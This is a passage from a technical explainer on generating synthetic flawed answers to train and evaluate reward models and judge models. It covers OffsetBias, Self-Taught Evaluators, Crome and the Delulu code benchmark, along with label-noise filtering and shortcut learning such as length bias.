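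In practice the advantage over RLCD was small. The table gives the accuracy of a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on held-out pairs from three existing preference datasets. PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, wrote the synthetic pairs.

| Training data | Question answering | General chat | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RLCD pairs only | 60.2% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
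| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Existing and RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Existing and RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Synthetic pairs alone were worse than the existing pairs, but adding them to the existing pairs helped. With the slightly larger Gemini-Nano-2, RLCD pairs alone beat RMBoost pairs alone by less than a point on each of the three datasets.

The list of aspects mattered more than the final quality check. Removing the list lowered accuracy on question answering from 68.0% to 63.7%, while removing the check lowered it only to 67.4%. The smaller drop suggests either that few rewrites failed or that the check missed the failures. Shen and colleagues also tried starting with an existing good answer and asking only for a worse version, much like the editing methods described above. This variant scored higher than standard RMBoost on two of the three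 datasets and did not require generating the first answer. Standard RMBoost used about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

The preferred answers still tended to be longer than the rejected ones under both methods, so length remained available as a shortcut.

### Asking for errors, not biases

The most direct method gives a model the user's question and asks for an answer that looks right but is wrong. Park and colleagues arrived at their version for OffsetBias after a failed first attempt. They had studied the mistakes of several judge models and identified six biases. The judges tended to favour:

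- longer answers
- answers with specific details such as numbers and cited authorities
- answers about a text that the user forgot to include
- answers that continue a supplied text instead of following the instruction
- answers to a question inside the supplied text
- answers that repeat familiar knowledge instead of meeting an unusual request

When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with each of these attractive features, they struggled to get answers that had the requested feature and were also suitably hard to recognize as wrong. They had more success when they named an error and left the style to GPT-4. Its answers were fluent and detailed by default, so they had some of these features anyway.

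Each prompt asked for one of five types of error and included one worked example. The types were a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing necessary part, and a slight departure from the instruction. For the request "Describe a type of bird", the wrong-fact example is an otherwise sound description of the kookaburra that places it in Korea instead of Australia. Before writing each answer, the model had to explain why the answer would seem right but be wrong. GPT-4 then checked the answers and removed any that were correct. The chosen answers came from existing datasets.

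GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may be able to write an answer with a specified bias. Recent methods still prompt for defined errors, but they check the answers more closely. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) starts with a checklist for each question. It uses one prompt to get an answer that meets every item and another to get a good-looking answer that fails only selected items. If a check shows that an answer fails the wrong items, a further prompt is used to repair it or to switch a single item from met to unmet.

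A developer can also train a model to write bad answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) first trains a reward model on correct and incorrect solutions. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write solutions with a high reasoning score but a wrong final answer. This is close to a direct search for hard negatives, since the training rewards wrong solutions that a reward model scores highly. The paper uses these solutions to train language models, not reward models.

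### Answering a different question

A model can also produce a bad answer while trying to write a good one. The developer changes the question slightly, has the model answer the new question well, and pairs that answer with the old question. For Denver, the new question might be "Why does pasta take longer to cook in Denver?", with this answer:

> Pasta takes longer to cook in Denver because water boils at a lower temperature there. The city lies about 1,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is lower.

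Every statement in the answer is true, but none gives the boiling point the user asked for. A reward model can't detect this flaw from the answer alone, because the flaw is that the answer doesn't match the question.

Park and colleagues took this method from LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading test pairs. GPT-4 writes a new question whose correct answer resembles the original's as closely as possible. In response to a second prompt, it checks whether the two questions really differ. The chosen answer comes from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, and GPT-4 writes the rejected one by answering the new question. Because the stronger model writes it, the rejected answer tends to be more detailed and attractive.

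*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) uses one model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write both answers. To get the worse one, a single prompt instructs the model to alter the user's question and then answer the altered version well. One pair in the paper shows how this can fail. The user asked for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers use the same formula and reach 35%, but one calls it a percentage difference and the other, apparently written for an altered question, calls it a percentage increase. The judge model found both correct but preferred the first for its supposedly more precise wording. If the first answer is labeled "chosen", training on the pair teaches the judge to invent a reason for a preference that hardly matters.

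### What OffsetBias changed in a reward model

Park and colleagues discarded pairs that were easy for two existing judges, which left 8,504 pairs in the OffsetBias dataset. The worse answer in 3,062 of these pairs is an answer to a different question, and in the other 5,442 it contains a requested error. GPT-4 wrote 4,398 of the erroneous answers and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other 1,044.

They tested the data on FsfairX, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training it further on new pairs alone might have made it forget what it knew. They therefore trained a second reward model on OffsetBias and about 71,500 pairs from FsfairX's original training data, then merged the parameters of the two models half and half. The RewardBench results were:

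| RewardBench category | FsfairX | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Overall, as reported | 85.8% | 89.8% |

Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where the bad answer is often more attractive. The small loss on Chat suggests the reward model became slightly worse at easy comparisons. The table doesn't include a merged model trained without the OffsetBias pairs, so part of the change could come from merging.

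Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Skywork-Reward* that RewardBench takes some of its pairs from LLMBar. One part of LLMBar uses the same altered-question method as OffsetBias, so when a reward model trained on such pairs is tested on RewardBench, part of the test resembles its training data.

Park and colleagues' ablation supports this concern. They removed one kind of pair at a time and tested the effect on a judge model, not on the reward model. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while MT-Bench compares the judge's choices with those of people and GPT-4. The first row averages the paper's scores on the parts of each test, weighted by size.

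| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Plus different-question answers | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Plus requested errors | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Plus both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Training on answers to a different question raised accuracy on LLMBar but had almost no effect on the other two tests, which don't include such answers. Training on answers with requested errors raised accuracy by almost 4 points on each of those two tests, but not on LLMBar. There were more answers with requested errors, which may explain part of their wider effect. Within LLMBar, the full dataset raised accuracy from 73.4% to 91.8% on the part that uses altered questions, but only from 59.6% to 60.6% on another part, GPTOut.

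Because Park and colleagues had asked for errors rather than biases, they could not control which biases the data would counter. On their small bias test, the number of pairs the reward model judged correctly rose from 7 to 14 out of 17 for length but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 for familiar knowledge. They acknowledge that counterexamples to a bias can create the opposite bias. They did not train a policy against the reward model, so the experiment does not show whether a policy would have stopped exploiting any of these weaknesses.

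### Which kind of bad answer teaches more?

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds more directly. They trained a judge model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, without human preference labels. Mixtral wrote a pair of answers to each of 20,582 user questions that called for reasoning. A model then compared each pair up to 15 times, giving its reasoning each time. If any of the verdicts on a pair matched the label, the researchers kept one matching verdict with its reasoning and trained the judge to reproduce it. They then repeated the process, using the improved judge to produce the verdicts.

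This training raised the judge's RewardBench score from 75.4 to 83.8 when the bad answers came from altered questions. When Wang and colleagues instead asked a model directly for a bad answer to the original question, and left the rest of the set-up unchanged, the score rose to 80.7.

The paper doesn't test why. One plausible reason is that a model asked for a bad answer has to go against its training, and may produce something strange or obviously wrong. A model given an altered question answers as it normally would, so its answer is as fluent and careful as the chosen one. The judge then has to check whether the answer fits the original question, which is useful for almost any task.

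Altered questions may also have produced better results because of how the methods were tested. RewardBench includes pairs made with altered questions, which gives that method an advantage. Wang and colleagues also tried only one direct request for a worse answer. Park and colleagues wrote a separate prompt with a worked example for every error, and their ablation suggests that a reward model can learn something from well-specified errors that it doesn't learn from altered questions.

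After five rounds, the judge's RewardBench score reached 88.3, and its accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Its agreement with human choices on MT-Bench barely rose, from 77.8% to 78.9%. The order of the answers still affected the final judge, whose RewardBench accuracy was 91.1% when the better answer always came second and 85.5% when it always came first.

### What newer reward models do with such data

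These results were competitive in 2024 but are now of mainly historical interest. In 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested many reward models on seven benchmarks, including FsfairX and the version with OffsetBias:

| Benchmark | FsfairX | With OffsetBias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 89.0 | +4.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 64.8 | +1.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.0 |
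| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 63.5 | +3.6 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 71.3 | +0.8 |
| PPE Preference | 63.1 | 59.2 | −3.9 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 57.8 | −12.4 |
| Average | 67.5 | 67.1 | −0.4 |

The reward model improved at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which is what PPE Correctness and JudgeBench measure. It got worse at predicting which chatbot answer people would vote for (PPE Preference), and much worse on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues report that PPE and RMB scores correlate well with how useful a reward model is in later training or selection. The losses are therefore more worrying than the slightly lower average suggests. They also found that going from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably improve results on the other benchmarks.

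Developers have also used OffsetBias as a small part of larger training mixtures. The 2024 Skywork-Reward collection included all 8,504 pairs, which made up about a tenth of its total. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that collection scored 87.3% on Chat Hard, compared with 67.3% for the same base model trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs. The two mixtures differed in many other ways, so the gain can't be credited to OffsetBias. The 2025 Skywork models started from a revised version of the collection and expanded it to 26 million selected pairs, of which OffsetBias could make up at most 0.03%. An 8-billion-parameter model from this series averaged 85.8 across the seven benchmarks. Language models wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pool that Liu and colleagues selected from, but those answers were not necessarily written to be flawed.

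Some newer judge models are still trained largely on altered questions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers. In 17,000 pairs, the rejected answer responds to an altered question. In the other 5,000, it is a model's failed attempt to solve a mathematics problem. The judge earned a reward for picking the right answer, with an additional incentive to pick it whichever answer came first.

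The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 93.3 on RewardBench, up from 85.4 before training. It also improved from 65.7 to 72.9 on PPE Correctness and from 48.6 to 60.0 on JudgeBench, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained more on that test, rising from 56.4 to 60.3. An earlier 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on the same pairs by a different method, scored 93.8 on RewardBench but only 56.6 on JudgeBench, so the training method accounts for some of the progress on harder tests. Whitehouse and colleagues' main results do not separate the effect of the altered questions from that of the natural mistakes in mathematics.

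## How hard should a flawed answer be, and how do you know it is worse?

Developers usually generate far more flawed answers than they train on. They discard pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a large margin, because training on them barely changes the model. They also discard pairs whose "flawed" answer is no worse than the chosen one. These filters conflict when a pair is hard to judge only because its answers are about equally good. If an edit changes 95 °C to 94 °C in the Denver answer, a good judge model will score the two versions almost equally. A difficulty filter may then keep the pair as a hard one, although the edit did not make the answer meaningfully worse.

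### Dropping the easy pairs

The simplest way to filter for difficulty is to have existing models judge each pair and drop the pairs they get right. For OffsetBias, Park and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on 268,000 human preferences. They dropped a pair only if both models picked the answer intended to be better. This filter and the removal of badly generated answers eliminated about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504, so they must have generated roughly 21,000.

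Srivastava and colleagues filtered pairs by a reward model's probability instead of a verdict. They trained a baseline reward model on the original preference data and kept a new pair only if the baseline's probability was more than 0.2 away from the label. For an ordinary pair the label is 1, so the baseline had to give the chosen answer less than an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin below ln 4, or about 1.4. For a tie pair the label is 0.5, so the probability had to be below 0.3 or above 0.7. They generated about eleven new pairs for every original pair and kept about two and a half after this filter and their other checks.

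Both filters measure difficulty for an earlier model. A pair that was hard for the baseline may become easy early in the new reward model's training.

### Hard pairs collect wrong labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs and 100 of them are mislabelled, meaning that people would prefer the supposedly flawed answer. A judge model picks the better answer 80% of the time, and the developer keeps only the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label. The judge disagrees with about 180 of the 900 correct labels and about 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The final set therefore has about 260 pairs, and 31% of them are mislabelled, up from 10%.

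A more accurate judge increases the share of mislabelled pairs. At 90% accuracy, the developer keeps 90 correctly labelled pairs and 90 mislabelled ones. Real filters have a smaller effect because they also keep pairs on which a model is unsure or only one of two judges fails, but they still raise the error rate. A developer who checks a random sample before applying the difficulty filter will therefore underestimate the error rate in the final training set.

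There are signs of this in code. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built *Delulu*, a benchmark of planted errors of the four types described earlier. They began with about 40,000 pairs of original and damaged lines, and asked four judge models whether each line was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex judged both lines correctly in 56% of the pairs with invented packages and 90% of those with undefined variables. The paper points out that some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts, because nobody had yet checked that the damaged lines were wrong.

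To select for difficulty, the researchers then kept only pairs where at least one judge had accepted the damaged line or at least two had rejected the original. This left about 58% of the first pool. Finally, they ran the code and removed pairs that did not behave as intended. On the remaining 1,951 pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex got both lines right 75% of the time for packages and 96% for undefined variables. Its accuracy rose even though the selection should have made the pairs harder. Wrong labels in the first pool probably explain part of the rise, but the final set also contains only files that can run on their own, and these may be easier to judge.

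### What wrong labels do to the margin

Assume that the reward model cannot tell the correctly labelled pairs of one kind from the mislabelled ones, so it gives them all the same margin $m$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$. Setting this to zero gives the margin at which training settles:

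$$m^{*} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of the labels wrong, $m^{*}$ is ln 9, or about 2.2, and with 30% wrong it falls to about 0.85. At a margin of 2.2, each correctly labelled pair pushes the margin up with a gradient weight of 0.1 and each mislabelled pair pushes it down with a weight of 0.9, so nine correct pairs balance one mislabelled pair. More data of the same quality adds equally to both sides, so it makes the estimate of $m^{*}$ more precise without changing its value.

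The table combines this with the earlier example, in which 10% of the labels are wrong before filtering and the developer keeps only the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label.

| Accuracy of the filtering judge | Pairs kept | Share mislabelled | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 10% | 2.20 |
| 70% | 34% | 21% | 1.35 |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 14% | 68% | −0.75 |

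As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the best margin is positive and the reward model still ranks these pairs correctly, so a test of ranking accuracy may not reveal a problem. But a policy is trained to maximize the total score. If a confident tone adds 1.5 points, a 2.2-point penalty for a wrong fact outweighs it, but a 0.85-point penalty does not.

The formula describes pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish. If the model can learn that in the Denver answer 94 °C is harmless and 91 °C is wrong, it can give the two edits different margins. A large model may also memorise individual pairs, and a short training run may stop before it reaches the optimum. An edit that leaves the answer equally good does a different kind of harm, because the pair teaches the model to penalise whatever traces the edit left behind.

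### Do harder errors make better training data?

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian and colleagues measured how often damaged lines of code pass as correct. Three small judge models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini) read each damaged line with its surrounding code and decided whether it was correct, without being told that it might be damaged. A line's fool rate is the share of judges that accepted it. Of almost 100,000 damaged lines, 57% fooled all three judges and under 5% fooled none. Among lines with invented packages, 83.5% fooled all three, presumably because the judges could not look up whether a package exists.

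The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 5,000 examples from each of three difficulty groups, keeping the mix of error types and languages the same. The paper's cut-offs for these groups do not quite fit a panel of three judges, but its row counts suggest that easy examples fooled at most one judge, medium ones two and hard ones all three. The table shows how often the trained model reproduced the developer's original line on Delulu, and gives results from the paper's other experiments.

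| Training examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| 5,000 easy | 32.7% |
| 5,000 medium | 37.4% |
| 5,000 hard | 37.7% |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 18.7% |
| About 100,000 | 61.7% |

The hard group beat the easy one by 5 points, and nearly all of that gain came between easy and medium. With 16,589 examples per group, the difference shrank to less than a point. Training on any of the three groups also made the model worse. The random sample scored far below even the easy group, although more than half of its examples should have been hard. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, which is almost three times as large as the one between hard and easy, so the 5-point gain is weak evidence that harder examples work better.

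The study also provides little evidence about reward models, because it trained a code model on only the original lines. The damaged lines were used only to choose which originals to include. A damaged line that happened to be valid code therefore did no harm, but in a reward model's training data the same pair would be mislabeled.

Erfanian and colleagues did use the damaged lines directly in a separate comparison of ORPO and DPO, which train a code model on chosen and rejected answers without a reward model. ORPO reached 62.4%, hardly more than training on the original lines alone. DPO fell to 24.2%, largely because the model kept writing after it should have stopped.

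A damaged line that fools every judge may contain a very subtle error or no error at all, so the fool rate mixes subtle errors with wrong labels. In this study, where nobody had run the code, the three judges accepted 78% of the damaged lines on average. The same models accepted about 21% of the verified errors in Delulu. The two sets also differed in language, judge prompts and the models that planted the errors, so the gap does not show how many labels were wrong.

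### Checking with a second model

The cheapest way to check a label is to ask another model. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 confirm that answers written to contain errors were actually wrong, and used weaker models to measure difficulty. This can find pairs that a weak judge misjudges but a strong one doesn't. If the strong model also misses the flaw, however, the developer throws away a real hard negative. GPT-4 had also written most of the answers it checked, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

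Newer checkers still miss errors. On Delulu, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 6.2% of the damaged lines and GPT-4o-mini accepted 28.4%. GPT-4o-mini also rejected 20.9% of the original lines.

A developer who has edited a good answer can make the check easier by showing the model both versions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of its five datasets of long solutions with annotated errors, built for research on supervising AI systems. Given both the correct and the flawed solution, a model identified the same first error as the annotators in 92.6% of problems drawn mainly from mathematics and engineering, and in 73.8% of graduate-level science problems. Models that saw only the flawed solution missed some of these errors.

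### Checking with a program

For code, running the files can provide much of the evidence that a flawed answer is worse. To verify Delulu, Erfanian and colleagues ran the original and damaged versions of each file in an isolated environment. They kept a pair only if the original ran without errors and the damaged version failed with the expected type of error.

This check cannot catch code that runs but gives the wrong result, so Delulu leaves out logic errors. The check also covers few files, since only about 5% of those collected could run without other files from the same project. Some planted errors are harmless. Many Python functions accept any named argument, so adding an invented one often causes no failure. Only 22 of Delulu's 374 Python pairs contain an invented argument. A crash also doesn't show that an error is plausible. Three software engineers reviewed the 1,957 pairs that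 had passed, rejected 6 and edited the damaged line in 207, for example to make it more convincing.

Tests with known outputs can catch logic errors too. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 plant subtle bugs in solutions to programming problems and used existing tests to confirm each bug. They then combined 325 buggy programs that GPT-4 had failed to recognise as wrong with 325 correct ones. Two programmers reviewed each program and disagreed with each other or with the label in only 32 of the 650 cases (about 5%), so the labels held up well even though the bugs were chosen because GPT-4 had missed them. Although a failed test is strong evidence of a bug, the chosen program can pass every test and still be incorrect.

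### Checking with experts

Medicine has no such test. For another dataset, Recchia and colleagues collected 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the answer key. Two clinicians with internet access worked on each question, spending a median of 29 minutes. For 97 questions (30%), neither chose the answer in the key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly British doctors may have followed different standards from the American exam. The researchers marked these questions as unreliable. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than planted, and there was no unselected set for comparison. Still, selecting questions where a strong model disagrees with the key should raise the share of doubtful labels.

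Experts also had to repair or discard many planted errors. GPT-4 planted errors in 187 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and engineering, but only 95 questions remained after manual review. Some original solutions contained mistakes or left out too much to check, and in other cases GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the remaining flawed solutions still reached the correct final answer, so checking only final answers would have missed them. For the graduate-level science problems, experts changed 165 of 198 flawed drafts, often to make the error subtler, so reviewing a flawed answer at that level can take as much expertise as writing one.

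Even careful reviewers disagree. In 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgery, two reviewers both found a problem in 598, and only one did in another 479. Reviewers' expectations may also affect their judgments. Partway through the medical study, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 45.6% to 57.6%, while the others' hardly changed. The engineers who reviewed Delulu could see which line was supposed to be damaged, which speeds up the work but may also make a reviewer more inclined to accept the label.

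## Can the reward model learn the recipe instead of the defect?

A reward model can rank synthetic pairs correctly without learning to recognise the planted defect. The method that produced the rejected answers may leave a trace in them, such as one generator's style or a typical length, and the reward model may learn to penalise that trace. A harmless feature may also appear only in rejected answers, which teaches the reward model to penalise it everywhere. For example, a developer who adds padded rejected answers to correct a preference for length can produce a reward model that prefers answers that are too short.

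### Traces of how the answers were made

Suppose a developer collects good answers from several models and has one model write all the bad ones. Any habit of that model, such as a favourite opening or layout, predicts the label. The reward model can spot the habit more easily than it can check facts, and doing so identifies the bad answer in every pair, including new pairs made the same way.

In OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers, various models wrote the chosen ones, and Park and colleagues deliberately made the rejected answers longer. They wanted to counter ordinary preference data, in which GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers and the preferred answer was usually longer. They suggest that their good results may have come from teaching the models to reject errors, or from teaching them to reject answers that read like GPT-4's. Their experiments don't separate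 the two explanations. If the second is right, the reward model could miss the same errors in another model's style and mark down good answers that sound like GPT-4.

A developer can look for such traces by training a simple classifier on style features alone and checking how often it predicts the correct label. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic answers that follow or violate a user's preferences, reports that no style-only classifier exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The two answers in a pair also shared much of their wording.

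A reward model can still exploit a cue that is right 65% of the time. If it had no other information, the formula for wrong labels in the previous section would give a best margin of $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.6. The best margin would be about 2.9 for a cue that is right 95% of the time, and it would grow without limit for a perfect cue. A reward model that also learns the defect relies less on the cue. But the classifier uses only the style features that the developer thought of, and a large reward model may learn others.

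### When a feature appears only in rejected answers

The second problem can arise even if the edits leave no trace of their author. Take the toy reward model from the first section again, with correctness and length as its only two features. Let $C$ be the number of parts of the question that an answer gets right and $L$ its length in tens of words:

$$r = aC + bL$$

The good Denver answer covers both parts of its question in 31 words, and the padded version covers both in 43. If every training pair is like this one, the margin is

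$$a(2 - 2) + b(3.1 - 4.3) = -1.2\,b$$

The loss no longer depends on correctness, so its derivative with respect to $a$ is 0 and training never changes $a$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $1.2\,\sigma(1.2\,b)$, which is always positive, so every training step lowers $b$.

If the reward model starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a moderate preference for length, and is trained until the padded pairs have a margin of 2, $b$ falls to about −1.67. The table shows the scores before and after training, including those for two answers that were not in the training data.

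| Answer | Parts answered | Words | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 31 | 3.55 | −3.17 |
| Padded answer | 2 | 43 | 4.15 | −5.17 |
| Answer without the reason | 1 | 16 | 1.80 | −1.67 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training worked in that the good answer now beats the padded one, and it would do so on any new pair of this kind. But the incomplete answer, which leaves out the reason, now beats the good answer by 1.5, and the empty answer beats them all. The incomplete answer starts to outscore the good one once $b$ falls below −0.67. At that point the margin on padded pairs is only 0.8, so the reward model still gives the good answer just a 69% chance of beating the padded one.

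A real reward model has far more features and could learn to recognise the stray sentence about sports teams. But nothing in these pairs favours that over counting words. Ordinary preference pairs in the training mixture would help, because their chosen answers are often longer and more complete.

With OffsetBias, Park and colleagues' reward model got 7 more pairs right on length and 4 fewer on familiar knowledge in the small bias test described earlier. An exact sign test on the changed verdicts gives a p-value of at least 0.016 for the gain on length and at least 0.125 for the loss on familiar knowledge, so chance could explain the loss.

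A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on the length part of the test, because the wrong answer there is the longer one. The gain on length therefore doesn't show that the reward model became neutral about length. The score on familiar knowledge fell because the reward model favored familiar text more than before, so that loss is a side effect, not a reversal of the bias. Because counter-examples can create the opposite bias, Park and colleagues warn that "mitigating biases by introducing new biases might be an unstable solution", and they recommend using OffsetBias only alongside other preference data.

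Detecting a reversal requires a test in both directions, such as Fein and colleagues' comparison of concise and wordy correct answers. By their standard, a correction should close the accuracy gap between the two without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether a reward model's scores should be completely unrelated to length, because people often prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a brief, vague one, and some explicitly ask for detail.

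### Crome: edits in both directions and tie pairs

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method, Crome, to teach a reward model about quality without a list of the shortcuts it might take. They started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed five attributes of a good answer. When the question asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the attributes were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Elsewhere, they give formatting and length as examples of spurious features, so whether a feature counts as quality depends on the question.

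Gemini then rewrote answers along one attribute at a time, improving rejected answers and degrading chosen ones. Each rewrite was paired with its original, with the improved answers labeled chosen and the degraded answers labeled rejected. Only the degraded answers are synthetic flawed answers. Because Gemini's rewrites appear as both chosen and rejected answers, its style is a much weaker clue to the label than GPT-4's style is in OffsetBias. Length can still be a clue when the edited attribute is completeness, because adding a missing reason lengthens the chosen answer and deleting one shortens the rejected answer.

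Srivastava and colleagues addressed this with tie pairs. They took two answers to the same question, either an original pair or an edited one, and attached both to an unrelated question. In the Denver example, the good and the padded answer might both become replies to "How do I renew a passport?" Both are now useless, so the label is a tie. If the reward model has learned that long answers are bad, it will score the padded one lower, and training will correct it. The answers don't need further rewriting, so there is no risk that a paraphrase accidentally changes their quality.

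The full loss adds a penalty for tie pairs to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores in a pair,

$$L = \sum_{\text{preference pairs}} -\log\sigma(\Delta) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie pairs}} -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The tie penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal. Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so it pulls the scores together more strongly the further apart they are, up to a limit of one half. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

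In the two-feature example, tie pairs limit the damage without repairing it. Suppose the developer adds one tie pair with the same 12-word difference for every padded pair. The two pulls balance when

$$\sigma(m) - 1 + \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

which gives $\sigma(m) = 0.75$ and a margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Then $b$ is about −0.92, and the incomplete answer still beats the good one by about 0.4. To fit both kinds of pair better, the reward model needs another way to recognise padding. Tie pairs make the length shortcut costly, which favours a more specific feature if the model can represent one.

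Attaching answers to an unrelated question has a weakness of its own. Imagine a reward model that looks at length only when an answer is relevant:

$$r = R\,(aC + bL)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a relevant answer and 0 for an irrelevant one. Both answers about Denver score 0 as replies to the passport question, whatever the value of $b$. The tie is already perfect, so the pair cannot correct the bias. Srivastava and colleagues' own illustration allows for this outcome. They write that tie pairs teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which would still let bullet points decide between two relevant answers.

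They also tried tie pairs that keep the original question. Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the quality of the chosen one, while trying to preserve the rejected answer's style. These pairs test style in answers to the original question, where it matters, but the quality didn't match perfectly and the rewriting changed some of the style.

### What the theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues support the edits with a theorem about an idealised case. It assumes that:

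- Every attribute of an answer is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on the quality attributes, taken singly and in pairs, and most of the possible terms have no effect.
- The learned reward may also use the spurious attributes, again singly and in pairs.
- Changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one.
- Each edit flips exactly one quality attribute and leaves everything else as it was.

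The developer then fits the learned reward to the true differences in reward between original and edited answers, choosing the coefficients with the smallest total size. Let $k$ be the number of quality attributes, $\ell$ the number of spurious ones and $m$ the number of edited answers. The error in the learned coefficients is roughly proportional to

$$\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1 \left( \frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k + \ell)}{m}} \right)$$

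where $\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1$ is the combined size of the true coefficients outside a group of the largest ones, whose number grows in proportion to $k$. If the true reward has few enough terms, this is zero and the method recovers them exactly. The number of spurious attributes enters only through a logarithm, so even thousands of them would do little harm.

The proof relies on perfect edits leaving the spurious attributes unchanged. Because the two responses in a pair never differ in these attributes, the attributes can't explain any difference in reward, and choosing the smallest coefficients gives them no weight. But a real reward model's weights don't start at zero, and although perfect edits avoid creating a new length bias, they don't directly remove an existing one. In the two-feature example, pairs that differ in correctness but not in length would raise $a$ and leave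 $b$ at its starting value of 0.5.

The fourth assumption also conflicts with the reason Srivastava and colleagues added tie pairs, which is that an edit to quality often changes style too. They describe the theorem as an indication of how the method may work, not as a prediction of real performance.

### How well Crome worked

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. Pairwise models are judge models that read both answers together and name the better one, while Bradley-Terry models score each answer separately. They compared Crome with ordinary training on the original pairs and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs built from answers to different questions. Crome and RRM used similar amounts of data, about 3.5 times as much as ordinary training, so RRM is the fairer comparison. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three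 training runs.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 | 81.22 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 | 82.54 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
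| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

In the pairwise setting, Crome scored higher than RRM in all four categories. In the Bradley-Terry setting, it scored lower than RRM by 0.93 points on Chat and 3.32 on Chat Hard. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored lower on both categories in both settings, by 0.84 to 3.07 points. With the small Gemma-2-2B, it scored lower only on Chat. Crome's average advantage comes mostly from safety and reasoning. Chat Hard, where the worse answer often looks more attractive, is the category most relevant to the shortcut problem, and Crome scored lower than RRM there in three of the six comparisons.

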